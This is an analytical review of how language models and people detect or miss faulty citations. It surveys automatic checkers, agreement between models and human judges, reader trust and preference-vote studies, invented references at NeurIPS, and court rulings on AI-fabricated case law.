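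Some of the mistakes were genuine misses. Qwen-3.6-Plus noticed the tortured phrase "device learning", but dismissed it as a minor typo and labelled the citation correct. For the miscounted annotations, Claude calculated the true figure, 278, but still accepted the writer's 300. Liu and colleagues find that models often correct an odd phrase or a wrong name in their reasoning before they judge the citation. The models then judge the corrected claim instead of what the writer wrote.

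VeriCite's errors are also deliberate distortions, and almost two-thirds of its citations are faulty. The scores therefore come from a sample whose errors are more clear-cut and more frequent than those in an ordinary paper, and the hardest part of the search was already done.

### Finding the passage

He and colleagues tested the whole process on natural citations from library and information science, starting from the full text of each source. They argue that earlier systems did badly partly because they used the writer's sentence as the search query. A sentence may contain the writer's own opinion, findings from other sources and several claims at once. Take an invented example, in which the second marker refers to the veltorin trial:

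"Older patients often stop treatment early [3], but veltorin cut admissions for heart failure and caused few side effects [7], so hospitals should stock it."

He and colleagues have a language model rewrite such sentences in three steps:

1. *Scope delimitation* keeps only the part that the chosen marker supports. Here, it removes the clause about stopping treatment and the advice to hospitals.
2. *Perspective alignment* makes the cited study the subject, so that the sentence begins "The study found that veltorin cut admissions".
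3. *Proposition consolidation* puts all the remaining claims in one sentence, joined by "and". The result here is "The study found that veltorin cut admissions for heart failure and that it caused few side effects."

A language model then reads the rewritten claim with every sentence of the source and selects up to ten relevant sentences. The model may paraphrase what it selects, so a program matches each selection to the original text and discards any without a match. Finally, a classifier labels the citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error.

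He and colleagues compared this method with the older approach, using 18 classifiers and 144 test citations. All 18 classifiers did better with this method. Nine were smaller language models trained for the task, and their average macro-F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.56. The other nine, general models such as GPT-5-mini that received only instructions, gained 0.10 on average. The paper reports these gains as 12 and 10 per cent, but they are differences in macro-F1, not relative increases.

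Most of the gain came from finding better passages. The next table shows the nine trained classifiers' scores with different evidence from the source, averaged over different wordings of the claim.

| Evidence given to the classifier | Share of human-selected sentences found | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | – | 0.444 |
| Keyword search with the original claim | 37.9% | 0.425 |
| Keyword search with the rewritten claim | 45.4% | 0.430 |
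| Language model search with the original claim | 50.1% | 0.439 |
| Language model search with the rewritten claim | 64.4% | 0.551 |
| Sentences selected by people | 100% | 0.550 |

Another model reranked the results of the keyword searches. Neither these searches nor the language model's search with the original claim did better than using the abstract. With the rewritten claim, the language model's search was as useful to the classifiers as human selection, even though it found only about two-thirds of the sentences people selected. He and colleagues think evidence has to reach a certain quality before classifiers benefit, but their experiment can't show how good it must be.

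By their measure of effect size, the choice of evidence mattered 3.7 times as much as the wording of the claim for the trained classifiers, and about 11 times as much for the general models. The veltorin example suggests why. If the search returns the sentence with the 24 per cent result but not the one with the patients' ages, no classifier can detect that the writer has dropped "over 65", and the citation will look accurate.

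Even with claims rewritten by people and sentences selected by people, the trained classifiers averaged only 0.56 and the general models 0.57. The best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 0.75 under those conditions and 0.69 when the whole process was automatic. It also did the rewriting and searching, which may have favoured it as a classifier. These scores are far below the correct-or-incorrect scores on VeriCite, partly because the third label requires a checker to judge how serious an error is. Natural errors are probably also harder to recognise than planted ones. Because He and colleagues merged their six original labels into three for these tests, the scores do not show which grades the classifiers missed.

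The process costs a little over one US cent per citation, nearly all of it for reading the full source. For a medical article with about 62 citations in its text, that comes to roughly 70 cents.

### Where models and people disagree

The largest comparison of human and model judgements comes from TREC, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's yearly evaluation of search systems. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how trained human judges and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, labelled the same citations as full, partial or no support. The citations came from answers that 45 search-augmented systems gave to 36 questions. Each judge saw one sentence and the first passage cited for it.

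The model and people agreed on 56 per cent of the 6,742 citations that people judged without seeing the model's labels. Given how often each used the three labels, they would have agreed on about 34 per cent by chance, so kappa is about 0.33. That is much lower than the agreement between human annotators in most studies of citation errors.

| Label | Human judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 | 3,110 |
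| Partial support | 1,652 | 2,421 |
| No support | 2,338 | 1,211 |

GPT-4o was the more lenient judge. It chose "no support" about half as often as people did and "partial support" much more often, tending to grade irrelevant sources as partial support. Thakur and colleagues give full support one point and partial support half a point, so the citations average 0.53 with the human labels and 0.64 with GPT-4o's. This leniency would matter if a developer used such a judge to reward a model during training.

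Still, GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the 45 systems in a similar order. A lenient judge can be good enough for comparing two systems, because it overrates both, but it is less reliable for checking a single citation or estimating the overall failure rate.

For another 4,165 citations, the human judges could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72 per cent. The higher agreement is weak evidence that the model was right, since the judges may have deferred to it.

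The human labels aren't fully reliable either. To study the disagreements, Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 citations. This person agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original human judges (0.07). A kappa of 0.27 is too low to support the researchers' conclusion that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges, but it does show that some of GPT-4o's apparent errors were errors by people. The 2024 agreement rates may not apply to the next TREC evaluation, which used longer questions that need evidence from several documents (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

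### Planted and natural overstatements

A small test suggests how much planted errors can make a checker look better than it is. *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 AI agents that writes a scientific paper from a researcher's code and results. One agent compares each citing sentence with the abstract of the cited paper. Another looks for claims that go beyond the study's own data, which is the same fault as in partial support, although no cited source is involved.

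The researchers took a finished paper and redirected five citations to works that did not support the text. In one case, a sentence about robust loss functions cited a paper on loss correction, a different technique. They also exaggerated six claims, for example by extending a result on one dataset to two. In three runs, the agents caught every planted error. Across those runs, they raised no false alarms on the six untouched citations and two on the 19 untouched claims.

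Two people then read five papers that this system or a single AI agent had written, and found five sentences that claimed too much. One stated that label noise lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only logistic regression. The agent that had caught every planted exaggeration caught three of these five. While one paper was being written, the agent had approved a similar sentence because it was linked to a finding that the data supported, and did not notice that the wording was broader than the finding.

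Nguyen and Bagci next had the agent list what a study had not tested and then judge the sentences. This time it caught four of the five and wrongly flagged 21 of 173 acceptable sentences, down from 24. They wrote the new rules after seeing these errors, so the improvement may not carry over to other papers. But the approach suits partial support in general, because a checker can more easily spot a missing limit that it has already written down.

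### Checking from an abstract, or without the source

Many sources are behind paywalls, so a checker can read at most their abstracts. Nguyen and Bagci's citation agent needed only abstracts to catch the five planted errors, but those citations pointed to papers on the wrong technique. Abstracts work less well when the checker has to confirm that a citation is sound. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on computer science excerpts and their references. The model accepted only 16 or 17 per cent of the correct citations when given the abstract and 36 to 38 per cent when given the full text, and it never accepted a wrong one.

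This strictness contrasts with GPT-4o's leniency in the TREC comparison, but the tasks differ. The TREC judges saw a passage that a search system had chosen for the sentence, and they could answer "partial support". Choi and colleagues attribute the wrong rejections to the model's limited knowledge of the field and its sensitivity to small differences in terminology. An abstract or a long article also gives the model less direct evidence than a selected passage. A checker that accepts so few sound citations would flag most of an ordinary reference list.

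*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without access to the cited source. Its benchmark, MisciteBench, has 6,350 miscitations of 254 papers, each from a different field. A language model wrote the miscitations, and a second model and human experts checked them. To keep models from answering from memory, Li and colleagues included a paper only if every model in a panel failed all ten questions about its contents.

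With the full text, Gemini 3 Pro recognised and correctly explained 96.8 per cent of the miscitations, and GPT-5 92.1 per cent. The weakest of the 23 models scored 54.8 per cent. BibAgent, the researchers' pipeline, selects a few relevant paragraphs, settles clear cases with a small model, and sends the rest to a larger one. It raised every model's score, to between 80.2 and 100 per cent, while processing 45 to 79 per cent less text.

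These scores are generous because a model had three attempts at each citation and needed to succeed only once. The benchmark also contains only miscitations, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a checker as strict as the one in Choi and colleagues' test could do well on it.

In the paywall test, Li and colleagues withheld the source and used only the 3,810 miscitations that a single passage could disprove, because subtler ones can't be settled without the text. Models that searched the web for substitutes scored between 2.1 and 36.2 per cent. They often found incomplete text or a different version of the paper and drew conclusions it didn't support.

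BibAgent instead relies on how other papers describe the source. It collects openly available papers that cite the source, extracts what each one attributes to it, and groups similar statements. It weights each group by how often its papers are cited and how prominent their journals are, with the weights adding up to 1. A group scores +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither. BibAgent accepts a citation if the weighted total is above 0.3 and rejects it if the total is below −0.3. It gives no verdict if the total falls between these thresholds or if fewer than six papers are available.

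Suppose that statements with a combined weight of 0.7 give veltorin's effect as 24 per cent, and the remaining statements, with a weight of 0.3, concern side effects. A claim that the effect is 42 per cent then scores −0.7, and BibAgent rejects it. The models using this method scored between 54.2 and 80.3 per cent without reading the source.

This method is least reliable for widely repeated errors, because later authors may all have made the same mistake. A vote among the papers that cited Porter and Jick's letter on opioid addiction would probably have approved the usual misquotation, and might even have rejected a correct account of it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reproduce collective misconceptions.

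Without the source's text, automatic checkers can catch most nonexistent sources and most wrong bibliographic details, if someone reviews the false alarms. They can also catch some misreported results if enough other papers describe the source correctly. An abstract is often enough to show that a source is irrelevant, but it is a poor basis for approving a citation. With the full text, current models catch most irrelevant sources and many reversed findings and wrong numbers. They also catch some citations where the source only partly supports the claim, but no test here gives a trustworthy rate for naturally occurring cases. The best evidence on those cases comes from Nguyen and Bagci, whose checker initially missed two of five overstated sentences.

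## What readers notice: experiments and preference votes

Readers can ignore citations that an automatic checker would examine, so it is worth measuring separately how often they open a source, whether a faulty citation lowers their trust in an answer, and whether it changes which of two answers they prefer. Participants in these studies were members of the public, students or researchers using AI systems. Reviewers and judges, who check citations as part of their work, may behave differently.

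### How often readers look

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 303 people recruited online in March 2024. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and read ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five with every answer. A program found the citations by searching Google for the text of the answer and taking the top results. However, 87 of the 197 participants who saw citations saw random pages found for other people's questions instead. Citations appeared as numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address.

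Participants hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.77 per cent), and 83 of the 197 participants (42.1 per cent) did so at least once. People who saw five citations were much more likely to do this than people who saw one (59 of 101, compared with 24 of 96), perhaps partly because a mouse is more likely to cross one of five numbers by accident. Hovering shows only an address, which may reveal that a page is on the wrong subject but not that a figure is wrong or an age limit is missing. The share of answers in which checking could have exposed a misreported source was therefore probably well below 9.77 per cent.

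Readers rarely look at references even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to question nine AI systems and assess the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22 per cent and a click rate of about 12 per cent. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems and was high even for systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems reliably, but the low rates are notable because the students had a reason to check the references.

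Clicks are a poor measure of scrutiny, however, because some readers probably click out of interest in an answer and others because they doubt it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a much larger experiment, found that people who trusted AI answers more also clicked more, but spent less time on the answers. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found that hovering was more common when trust was low.

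### Whether a bad reference lowers trust

Li and Aral published their hypotheses and analysis plan before running their experiment on 4,927 American adults in 2024. Participants read answers from Google's AI search feature to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 814 saw the answers without references, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and whether they would share it with a friend.

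For each question, the researchers randomly showed each participant in the second group either the original references or an altered set. For seven of the nine questions, the altered set had a broken, invalid or hallucinated reference in place of one of the originals. References raised both trust and willingness to share, and the altered sets raised them as much as the originals did, even though the researchers had told participants at the start that they might see fictitious information.

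The experiment tested one bad reference per answer, so a participant who opened a link might well have opened a sound one. For the questions on inflation and vaccines, the researchers changed nothing because Google's own references were already hallucinated. Those two questions could not show a difference, and including them would shrink an average effect by about two-ninths. The result is good evidence that one bad reference reduces trust in an answer only slightly. It is weaker evidence about answers in which every reference is bad, and the experiment did not test altered claims because the text stayed the same.

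Ding and colleagues replaced every citation with a random one. On their ten-point scale, having citations added 0.39 points to trust, and making them random took away 0.27. They conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. But the estimated gain from random citations over no citations is only about 0.13 points, and the two figures each have a standard error of about 0.09, so the data are also compatible with no benefit from random citations. The published code also treats ten ratings from one person as independent observations, which probably makes the standard errors too small.

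The loss of 0.27 points is also hard to explain as a reaction to bad citations. A random citation looked like a valid one until the participant hovered over it, and participants hovered in only about one answer in ten. For those checks alone to lower the average by 0.27, trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by roughly 2.7 points. But the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Most of the loss may therefore come from chance differences between the two groups of participants.

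Answers with no citations averaged 7.73, and participants did not trust answers significantly more when they had checked the citations and these were random (p = 0.38). This suggests that checking a bad citation removes its benefit, but doesn't prove it, because participants chose which answers to check and probably checked the ones they already doubted. After participants found a random citation, their trust in the next few answers did not fall significantly.

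### Votes by the general public

In a preference vote, readers compare two answers instead of rating their trust in one. Developers use these votes to rank and train models, so each vote can affect people other than the reader who cast it.

An early study of four AI search engines (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) seemed to show that people prefer answers with less accurate citations. Annotators rated each answer's helpfulness before judging its citations. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5 per cent) and the lowest average helpfulness rating (4.34 out of 5), while YouChat had the least accurate citations (63.6 per cent) and the highest rating (4.62). Across the four systems, the correlation between citation accuracy and helpfulness was −0.96.

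That correlation compares the averages of four systems, not two answers to the same question, and the ratings differ by only 0.28 points. Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that copying explains the correlation. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution from its sources. The citations were accurate because the text matched the pages, but the answer was not very useful. If they are right, people disliked the irrelevant text and did not prefer bad citations.

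In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes from the public on a website where a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous search-augmented models side by side, and can vote for one. The site gathered 12,652 votes between March and May 2025. For 780 of its conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, divided the answers into claims, read the page cited for each claim, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.

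The researchers then estimated how the number of citations of each type relates to winning. They used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI system a strength and predicts the winner from the difference. With a citation feature added, the chance that answer A beats answer B is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βd))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two systems, d is how much more of the feature system A has than system B, in standardised units, and β is the estimated coefficient. For two equally strong systems, A's chance of winning is 50 per cent when d is zero. It is 57.1 per cent when A is one unit ahead in supporting citations (β = 0.285) and 56.8 per cent when A is one unit ahead in irrelevant citations (β = 0.273).

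One standardised unit may be a different number of citations for each type, so the near-identical coefficients do not mean that one irrelevant citation is associated with the same gain as one supporting citation. If the number of irrelevant citations varies less from answer to answer, a unit contains fewer of them, and each would be associated with a larger gain than a supporting one.

The number of contradicting citations was not significantly related to votes. Users may not have noticed contradictions, or the sample may have been too small to detect a penalty. Contradictions are probably much rarer than the other two types, which would make their coefficient less certain.

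Miroyan and colleagues state in the abstract that the number of citations influences users, but they describe their analysis as "purely correlational". They did not add irrelevant citations to some answers and compare them with otherwise identical answers. Longer answers also won more often, with a coefficient of 0.334, and a longer answer has room for more claims and more citations of every type. Users who voted for the fuller answer would therefore produce the same pattern even if they ignored the citations.

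When the researchers inspected citations labelled irrelevant, they found some to loosely related pages and some where the claim departed subtly from its source. Some of these are grades 4 or 5 on the five-grade scale. The result may therefore partly reflect how hard subtle misreports are to spot, rather than indifference to pages on the wrong subject.

### Votes by researchers

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Their first voters were 102 graduate and PhD students, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and the site later accepted votes from other researchers. A search system finds 30 passages from papers and gives them to both models. Another model then puts both answers into the same plain format, with citations by author and year.

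The SciArena team sampled 3,000 of more than 20,000 votes and had OpenAI's o4-mini label the citations. Answers with more supporting citations again tended to win, but those with more unsupported citations tended to lose. The table shows, for each site, the chance that an answer wins when it is one standardised unit ahead.

| Feature | Search Arena: coefficient | Chance of winning | SciArena: coefficient | Chance of winning |
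|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57% | 0.155 | 54% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% | −0.154, merged with contradicting | 46% |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | – | Merged with irrelevant | – |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% | 0.039 | 51% |
| Length of answer | 0.334 | 58% | 0.141 | 54% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their voters clearly prefer relevant, correctly attributed citations. But because they merged irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category, the penalty they found may not apply equally to both. They could have found the same negative coefficient if voters punished contradictions severely and ignored irrelevant sources.

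Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. Their model controls for the length of each answer, how much of its content the other answer lacks, and differences between AI systems and types of question, and it separates the number of citations from their diversity. With the other features held equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in their diversity raised it by 1.8 points.

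This seems to contradict the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found for the number of citations, but the two figures measure different things. Hou and colleagues calculate diversity from the share of citations that go to each source, as −Σ p log₂ p. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and citing each paper twice doubles the number of citations without changing the diversity. So when diversity is held constant, extra citations are often repeat citations of the same papers. The voters may have disliked the repetition or clutter without objecting to more sources.

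Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a second dataset, ResearchQA, which had 169 usable comparisons by annotators with PhD-level expertise. Some of its answers have a numbered marker with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that no marker points to. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points.

This is the largest penalty for a citation fault in any of these studies of human votes, and readers can see the fault without opening a source. The penalty may not be entirely a reaction to mismatches, though, because every comparison was between the same two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them produced most of the mismatches, the estimate could include other reasons for disliking its answers. The sample is also small, and Hou and colleagues stress that all their results are correlations.

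Neither of their analyses measures whether a source supports its claim, so the evidence that researchers penalise unsupported citations still comes from one set of 3,000 votes with labels from one model.

### Why the two groups of voters differ

Expertise may explain the difference between the two sites, but no one has tested this by showing the same answers to researchers and the public. A researcher may recognise "Li et al. 2025" as a paper on another subject, or know that a reported effect is implausibly large, without opening the source. A member of the public who asks about an unfamiliar subject has less knowledge to check the answer against. Li and Aral found that references raised trust less among people with a college degree, but that comparison combines valid and invalid references, so it suggests that educated readers are less impressed by references in general, but not that they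 are better at finding the bad ones.

Access to the sources explains less. Hou and colleagues report that annotators in both of their datasets could consult the cited papers, but this does not show how often they did. Participants in Li and Aral's experiment could also open every link, yet a bad reference made no difference to their trust. Access helps only readers who use it, and SciArena's first voters, who were researchers with an hour of training, may have been more willing to do so.

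The task differed as well. Someone who asks which papers have studied a question wants the references themselves, so an irrelevant one makes the answer worse, whereas someone who asks for advice on a laptop may ignore the sources. Even within Search Arena, the number of citations was most strongly related to votes when users asked for analysis and had no significant relationship when they asked for step-by-step guidance. SciArena also gave both models the same passages, while Search Arena's models ran their own searches. A model that searched more widely might have given a better answer and also cited more irrelevant pages.

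Errors in the automatic labels could explain part of the gap. Suppose that users on Search Arena rewarded supporting citations and ignored irrelevant ones, but Gemini labelled many supporting pages as irrelevant. The "irrelevant" category would then include many supporting citations, which would move its coefficient towards theirs. Miroyan and colleagues had experts validate some of the labels, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. SciArena's labels have a different weakness, because o4-mini judged each citation from the retrieved content and could have marked a paper as irrelevant when the support was elsewhere in the text.

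Careless voting is a less likely cause. Three experts re-judged 100 Search Arena comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the original voters 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On SciArena, agreement between experts averaged 82 per cent. Random votes would pull every coefficient towards zero, which could help explain why Search Arena shows no clear penalty for contradictions, but would not turn a penalty for irrelevant citations into a bonus as large as the one for supporting citations.

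The most plausible reasons for the difference are the voters' expertise and the task. SciArena's voters were researchers asking about research, so their votes cannot show which mattered more. The safest conclusion is that votes sometimes penalise unsupported citations, but developers cannot assume that votes from the general public will.

### An experiment on all five grades

None of these studies showed the same people all five grades of failure. Li and Aral came closest with human readers, but they altered only references. Hou and colleagues tested the same judges on several planted faults, but the judges were language models.

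In that test, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and had four open models choose again. Giving the references future years, giving them wrong past years or shuffling the words in their titles made the models 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to choose the altered answer. Swapping web addresses between references reduced the likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the models. Wrong past years had a larger effect than future years on all four models, although future years are the more obvious error. The models could not open any sources, and every alteration was a form of grade 2, so the results are little evidence of whether models or people notice a misreported finding.

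A fuller experiment could start with a few dozen true claims that have known sources. The researchers would write six versions of each claim, one sound and one for each of the five grades, like the accurate statement and five spoiled citations for the veltorin trial. Each reader would see every grade but never two versions of the same claim, and the researchers would randomly assign the faults to claims. All the answers would have the same length and number of citations, which would remove the main alternative explanations for the votes on Search Arena.

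The readers should include specialists and members of the public, working on the same material. Half of each group could see the relevant passage next to the claim, and the other half would have to open the source. If readers caught the missing "over 65" only when they were shown the passage, the problem would be that they don't open sources. If they missed it even then, the problem would be that the omission is hard to notice.

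Besides recording clicks and trust, the researchers should ask readers afterwards what they believe about each claim. This would directly measure false belief, a kind of harm that trust ratings and votes do not capture.

Measuring preferences would need a separate stage in which readers choose between two differently worded answers, one sound and one spoiled. Suppose that readers check one pair in ten, every check exposes the fault, everyone who finds it rejects the spoiled answer, and all other readers choose at random. The sound answer would then win 55 per cent of the time, and researchers would need about 780 independent votes for each grade to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If only half of the checks exposed the fault, as might happen with a figure deep in a long article, the sound answer would win 52.5 per cent of the time and the number of votes needed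 would rise to about 3,100. Search Arena analysed support in 780 conversations for all types of citation together, so it could easily have missed a penalty of this size for contradictions.

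## What reviewers, editors and courts catch

Ordinary readers seldom open a source, but moderators, peer reviewers, editors and judges read documents partly to find fault with them. Still, most invented references (grade 1) get past the people who screen scientific papers. Courts have exposed many invented cases, helped by opposing lawyers who gain from finding them. We have much less evidence on how often paper screeners or courts notice that a writer has misreported a real source.

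### Moderators and journals

Zhao and colleagues estimated how many invented references reach four archives. They also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2 per cent of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Yet the researchers estimate that 78.8 per cent of invented references pass moderation.

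The two figures are consistent because moderators reject few manuscripts. If the ratio of 4.5 held throughout, the rejected manuscripts contained only about 6 per cent of all references, but 21 per cent of the invented ones. arXiv's moderators do not audit reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults. The 78.8 per cent therefore does not show how well moderators would detect invented references if they looked for them.

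Journals seem to remove few invented references from the preprints they publish. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references with their published versions, and 85.3 per cent of those references were still there. This figure may overstate how much reviewers and editors miss, because the sample leaves out preprints that journals rejected, and some untraceable references may be to real works that nobody had a reason to remove. The figure could also be too low, because authors may have deleted some of the other 14.7 per cent while revising, without prompting from a reviewer.

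### What reviewers report doing

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers about how they handle references and received 94 valid responses. They found that 76.7 per cent of reviewers do not check references thoroughly, but this figure comes from only 30 respondents. Eighteen skim the reference list, five do not look at it and seven check it carefully. With so small a sample, the true share of similar reviewers who do not check thoroughly could be anywhere from about 59 to 88 per cent.

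Reviewers who check references look more often for missing work than for invented papers. Of 30 reviewers asked what they check for, 28 chose missing related work and only 10 chose whether the cited papers exist. Fifteen had rarely or never clicked on an identifier to confirm that a paper was real, and 24 had never suspected a submission of containing invented references.

The respondents do seem to care about bad citations. Of the 94, 56 would immediately reject a paper in which they found more than about five wrong or fake ones. But 86 say authors are primarily responsible for making sure that references are genuine, and only three say reviewers are.

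Authors do not always check either. Xu and colleagues report that 39 of the 94 respondents (41.5 per cent) have ever copied reference entries from the internet without checking them, and 26 of those 39 do so rarely. Of the 84 who answered a question about checking claims, 48 said they always confirm that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it. Yet 38 of 84 would cite a paper from its abstract or title if they could not get the full text, which makes misreported sources and partial support (grades 4 and 5) more likely. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have exaggerated their diligence.

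None of the survey's questions for reviewers covers whether they compare a claim with its source. The survey helps explain why invented references survive peer review, but it does not measure how many misreported sources reviewers catch.

### One hundred invented references at a leading conference

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, after three to five experts had reviewed each one. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of them. Its staff checked the flagged references, and the company reported 100 invented ones in 53 papers. Ansari (2026) sorted these 100 references into five kinds in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*.

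| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | An article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" that the named journal never published |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27% | The real authors of a 2020 paper, with the wrong title, volume and pages |
| Identifier hijacking | 4% | An invented title and authors with an arXiv number that belongs to another paper |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2% | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
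| Semantic hallucination | 1% | A plausible but nonexistent title, credited to an author who may be a real specialist |

Some of the 100 citations misattribute a real source, which is grade 2 on the five-grade scale. One is to a real paper on testing how models reason, but it omits two of the paper's authors, adds someone who didn't write it and names the wrong conference.

Ansari argues that these references get past reviewers because they mix real and false details, and a busy reviewer checks only one detail. The reviewer may see that the title suits the field, that the link opens a genuine paper, or that an author's name is familiar, and accept a reference that is false as a whole.

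This is plausible, but Ansari did not observe any reviewers and had no data on invented references that reviewers had caught, so the study can't show that mixed references pass review more often than others. Ansari also reports that all 100 references combine more than one kind of fault, but this was inevitable because the coding procedure gave every reference both a primary and a secondary label.

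The two placeholder references point to a simpler explanation. At least for these papers, the reviewers probably did not read the reference list closely, and the authors can't have either. One reference lists "Firstname Lastname" as an author, an error anyone could see without checking a catalogue, and includes a note that its web address is "to be updated".

Invented references can also reappear after being corrected. Ansari found one of the 100 in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors had corrected it in later versions. The NeurIPS authors, or the model they used, may have taken it from that first version.

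Expertise doesn't always prevent such errors. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of invented references in biomedical papers, nearly let one through himself, but an editor caught it. One incident doesn't show how often editors catch these errors, but an editor can look up a reference as well as a specialist can.

### The record of court cases

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to show a judge what the law is, so an invented case is the legal equivalent of an invented study. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of rulings that deal with content made up by AI. Charlotin normally includes a ruling only if the court found or implied that someone relied on such content, not if an opponent merely alleged it.

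*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. People without a lawyer account for about 60 per cent of the American cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

The database separates fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented material and outdated material. Fabricated cases are grade 1. A false quotation attributes words to a real decision that does not contain them, so it is usually a misreported source (grade 4). Misrepresented cases are real but do not support the argument, and may be grade 3, 4 or 5. Outdated material falls outside the scale, because a writer can report a decision accurately even if it is no longer good law.

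One filing can contain several of these faults. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss a personal injury claim. Charlotin lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The best-known fabrication, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, has a name similar to that of a real but unrelated 2008 case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*. Invented academic references often borrow from real works in the same way.

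When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the cases, the lawyers who had cited them stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written these copies too, and they cited more nonexistent cases. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

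Castel attached a copy of the Varghese opinion to the ruling, with a warning not to cite the opinion. The two main legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, imported its text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but UNC Law Library found only one that cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer and warned of the danger of invented cases. Legal publishers now label rulings that discuss invented citations and try to keep those citations from linking to anything. Google Scholar, by contrast, lists some invented references as ordinary entries.

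### Which faults the rulings mention

Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most common type among the first 719 incidents in Charlotin's database. In more recent entries, the types overlap. The table covers the 50 newest rulings when the database's total stood at 1,522, dated 19 to 29 May 2026.

| Faults listed for the ruling | Rulings | With a fine or costs order |
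|---|---|---|
| Fabricated material only | 12 | 3 |
| Fabricated and misrepresented, with or without false quotations | 26 | 1 |
| Fabricated material and false quotations | 4 | 1 |
| False quotations only | 4 | 0 |
| False quotations and misrepresented material | 1 | 0 |
| Misrepresented material only | 1 | 0 |
| No category given | 2 | 0 |

Fabricated material appears in 42 rulings, misrepresented material in 28 and false quotations in 14. None of the rulings is in the outdated category. Misrepresentation almost never appears alone. In 26 of those 28 rulings, the court also found fabricated material, and in another it found a false quotation.

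One possible reason is that people who let AI invent a case also let it misstate real ones. Another is that judges find the misstatements only after discovering a nonexistent case, which prompts them to read the other cases cited. If the second explanation is right, many filings with misstated cases but no invented ones never reach the database. Both explanations could be true, and the rulings do not show how much each contributes.

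There is too little evidence here to show whether courts punish fabrication more severely than misrepresentation. All five fines and costs orders followed fabrications, but only six of the categorised rulings involved no fabrication. If courts fined those six at the same rate as the rest, we would expect less than one fine. In the only ruling on misrepresentation alone, the court warned a person who had no lawyer. One of the harshest outcomes involved only false quotations. A federal court in Alabama disqualified a lawyer from the case, barred the lawyer from the court for six months and referred the matter to the bar.

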